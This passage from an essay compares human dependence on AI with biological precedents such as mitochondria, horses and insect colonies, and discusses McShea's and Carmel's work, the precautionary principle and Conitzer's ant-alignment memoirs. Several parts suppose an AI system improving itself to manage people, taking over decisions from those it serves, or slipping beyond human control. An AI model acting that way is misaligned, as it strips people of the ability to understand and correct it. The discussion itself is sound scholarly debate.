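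If AI needed human labour and forced people to supply it, those people would be more like sterile workers. The comparison is useful for asking whether each side could punish the other. It is less useful for asking whether the work is worth doing, because people would lack the stake in the outcome that a worker bee has through kinship under Hamilton's rule. Horses before the engine are a closer match in this respect, because they worked for a species they were not closely related to.

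Body cells fit none of these futures well, because their cooperation depends on descent from a single fertilised egg. They are a better model for many copies of one AI system, which share learned parameters roughly as cells share genes. In that model, cancer corresponds to a faulty copy that spreads. Preventing that spread is an alignment problem, but it has little to do with how people would fare as parts of a larger system.

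Replacement requires the fewest new assumptions because it needs no merger, no control over who has children and no AI that wants anything. It is already possible for a substantial share of well-defined remote work. Enforced service is the least plausible in the long run, because robots would probably serve an AI system better than unwilling people. But more than one comparison could be right at the same time. A technician who repairs AI hardware might be in the mitochondrion's position while a translator is in the horse's, and the technician could also end up in the horse's position once robots can do repairs.

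### The case that none of them fits

All five comparisons could fail because AI is too unlike the wholes that biologists study. Estep objects that much speculation about AI assumes it will behave like a living organism, especially a human. Evolution shaped human minds to serve reproduction, whereas engineers build AI. Boudry makes a similar point about the word "goal". He argues that an AI system's goals are narrow targets for particular tasks, while an animal's are lasting drives that hold in almost any situation and come with a deep impulse to survive.

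If this objection is right, we can't predict how AI would treat people from how farmers treat chickens. The objection doesn't apply to the comparison with horses, because tractors replaced horses without having any desires.

People may also be too unlike the parts of complex cells, bodies and insect colonies for the comparison to hold. McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, doubts that human societies belong in the same class as these. He argues that, to a biologist who knows the earlier transitions well, humans don't seem to be "even on the same road". He doesn't claim to have shown that societies are not individuals, and he admits that his evidence is mostly impressionistic. His paper is about human societies without AI, but each of his reasons is worth testing on a whole that includes AI.

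Selection can turn a group into an individual only if the group is already distinct, which for McShea means that its members have stronger connections with each other than with outsiders. The cells in an organ meet this condition. Human groups can be less distinct, because one person may belong to a family, a tennis club, a university department and a school board, each with different members. McShea compares this loss of structure to chocolates in a box that start to melt and run together.

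This reason applies strongly to AI as people use it today, because one model serves millions of people in different families, firms and countries. It applies much less to the pairs that Rainey proposes, in which each person has one inherited device. Belonging to several groups also protects people. Someone who loses a job still has a family and a tennis club, but a person whose relationships all run through a single AI system may have no other source of support.

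McShea distinguishes three ways in which one entity can do better than another. It can last longer, as some single-celled organisms do by forming a tough cyst. It can grow larger, as an aspen clone does by spreading across a hillside. Or it can leave more offspring. He thinks only selection through reproduction is powerful enough to produce complex adaptations, because it tests many variants at once. Human societies mostly persist or spread instead, so on his view selection among them is mostly too weak to produce such adaptations.

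Nejad Kourki considers this the most important of the four reasons and cites the philosopher Kim Sterelny in support. Bands of foragers competed with few other bands, and new generations of bands appeared slowly, yet people adapted to new conditions fairly fast. Sterelny thinks that counting a band's population growth as reproduction doesn't solve the problem, because a large tree is not fitter for having more cells.

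This is a good reason to deny that people and a central AI system would form a new evolutionary individual, and Rainey's account of his three routes supports the same conclusion. But such a whole could still become tightly organised. McShea's argument assumes that improvements come from selection, which is slow when there are few competitors. Engineers can improve a single AI system directly and keep the improvements when they retrain it. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* compares this to the inheritance of acquired traits, and the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research warns that evolving AI could also improve itself by design, without waiting for random mutations. An AI system with no rivals and no offspring could therefore become much better at managing people within a few years.

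**Humans have a weak division of labour.** A firefighter occasionally becomes a pianist, whereas a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. McShea gives special weight to specialisation in reproduction, following a model by Carl Simpson. If a colony founds a new one from a large sample of its members, some of them will probably be defective. A small set of dedicated breeders reduces this risk, and the other members can then specialise in different jobs. Simpson found this pattern across thousands of social and colonial species. Bryozoans, tiny marine animals, have dedicated breeders and members that specialise in feeding or defence. Corals have no dedicated breeders and almost no division of labour. Among humans, nearly any small random group could found a new society.

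This counts for less when the whole includes AI. People and AI systems differ from the start, as the host cell and the ancestor of mitochondria did, so they can divide work without a breeding caste. It matters more whether people could take back the tasks they had given up, since they can change careers only if someone still hires people for the new job.

The sieve cells that carry sugar through a plant are an extreme case of the simplification McShea found in body cells. They have hardly any internal parts because the cells beside them supply what they need. He finds nothing comparable in human anatomy and thinks people are still physically capable of surviving alone in the wild.

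AI is unlikely to change human anatomy soon, because natural selection is slow. But McShea expects wholes to simplify the behaviour of their parts as well as the parts' anatomy, and people can lose skills within a lifetime. The students and doctors who did worse without AI after getting used to it are an early sign that this could happen. Researchers could track the loss by counting the kinds of task that people can still do unaided.

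McShea leaves two possibilities open. Either humans have not gone far towards becoming parts of a social individual, or they have gone far by such a different route that the usual signs are missing. The second possibility deserves more attention where AI is involved, because people could become completely dependent and still fail to meet a checklist based on bodies and beehives.

Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, asks whether human society is already going through a transition in individuality. As Nejad Kourki explains, Carmel finds no reproductive specialisation in humans but emphasises that people have become less able to live apart from society. Carmel predicts that societies' control over their members will keep rising unless a society collapses, when it will fall suddenly. Nejad Kourki replies by citing historical work by David Graeber and David Wengrow, in which some of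 the earliest cities, in Mesopotamia, the Indus Valley and Ukraine, seem to have become complex without the same degree of control from above. If so, people can depend on a large system and still have a say in how it runs. But those cities had no machine that could run them without their inhabitants, so they are limited evidence about AI.

### Parts that can foresee the change

People can predict that they might become dependent on AI, argue about whether to allow it and pass laws to prevent it, whereas bacteria, sheep and horses did not know what was happening to their lineages. People also design the system they might depend on, which has no parallel in the precedents; the bacterium that became the mitochondrion, for example, did not build its host.

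According to a press release on Rainey and Hochberg's 2025 article, carried by the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, whether humans and AI merge will depend less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. This is probably the best reason not to treat any precedent as a forecast.

Foresight is useful only if people recognise the change while they can still act on it. In his 2026 paper, Rainey suggests this could be difficult because AI first appears as a tool, and a tool looks subordinate even as organisations come to rely on it. For example, a government might not notice when its tax office became unable to work without AI, though it would probably notice a law requiring every child to inherit an AI device.

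People who foresee the same danger can also disagree about how to respond. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want governments to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, because some experts think AI could cause society to collapse.

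Boudry replies that applying the principle means weighing the risks of a new technology but not the harm of doing without it. He argues that excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. But he notes that even Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of the principle, makes an exception for catastrophic and irreversible harm. That exception suggests that caution about AI is most justified for decisions like letting it run a country's army and police, because the country might never be able to take control back, whereas a school can drop an AI tutor the next year.

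The power to design AI could be people's greatest advantage. Müller and colleagues recommend that humans keep complete, centralised control over how AI systems reproduce. This would reverse the pattern in every precedent in the table, where someone or something else came to control much of the part's reproduction. But a few companies design AI, and most people can influence them only as customers or voters. Centralised control would also give its holders great power, and people would need some protection against them too.

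### When the weaker party sets the goals

In the precedents, what became of the weaker party depended on natural selection or on what the stronger party wanted. Many AI researchers hope instead for a stronger party that does what the weaker one asks. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer (2025), in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, tests this hope by imagining that ants have somehow made humans want to do what ants would ask for, and considers whether the ants would benefit. In his seven short fictional memoirs by these humans, none of the arrangements is completely satisfactory.

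In the first memoir, humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but never study anything else. When ants start dying from a disease, the humans have no idea what to do. In the second, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed them on huge farms and release them next to the nests. The ants could not have ruled this out in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

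In the next three memoirs, humans have more knowledge but are restricted in how they use it. In the first, they study science in their spare time but keep to their usual jobs, and they identify a deadly fungus but do nothing about it. In the second, they may only give information. They can tell ants where to find food but can't explain infection. In the third, they may act only in ways that ants would recognise. They lead sick ants away from the nest but are not allowed to develop an antifungal, and many colonies collapse. Some of these restrictions resemble real proposals, such as building AI that only answers questions.

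The humans produce stranger results when they have more freedom to act. In the sixth memoir, they fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants from new diseases, volcanoes and eventually the ageing sun. But they treat the anthill as sacred, so no ant leaves Earth. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some of them through space at close to the speed of light, so that they can see other colonies develop faster.

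This picture adds a danger missing from the table. Conitzer's humans are devoted to the ants, yet colonies still die because ants can't ask for a medicine they can't imagine. A servant that only follows instructions is limited by them, but one with more discretion starts to make the decisions. The ants on the spaceship could easily be mistaken for the council's pets. Whether AI is serving people or keeping them as pets may depend on whether people understand what it is doing and can change its instructions.

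Conitzer's comparison of humans to ants could greatly exaggerate the gap between humans and AI, because a person, unlike an ant, can ask what an antifungal is and understand the answer. Conitzer says he means only AI that is as far above humans as humans are above ants, and he thinks many alignment researchers have something more modest in mind. But he doubts that humans can understand everything important. He points out that physicists still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum mechanics after a century. He also sets aside the possibility that people could merge with AI, which might narrow the gap.

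Conitzer suggests that aligning such a system really well could be "philosophy-complete", meaning it would require answers to all the problems of philosophy. One of these is whether there are moral facts that an AI system could discover. If there are, people might feel safer leaving decisions to it, though they might not like what it found. He doesn't think this makes the task hopeless. Computer scientists often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly, and he thinks people might do the same here with help from less advanced AI, or by taking a long time to reflect before anyone builds superintelligence.
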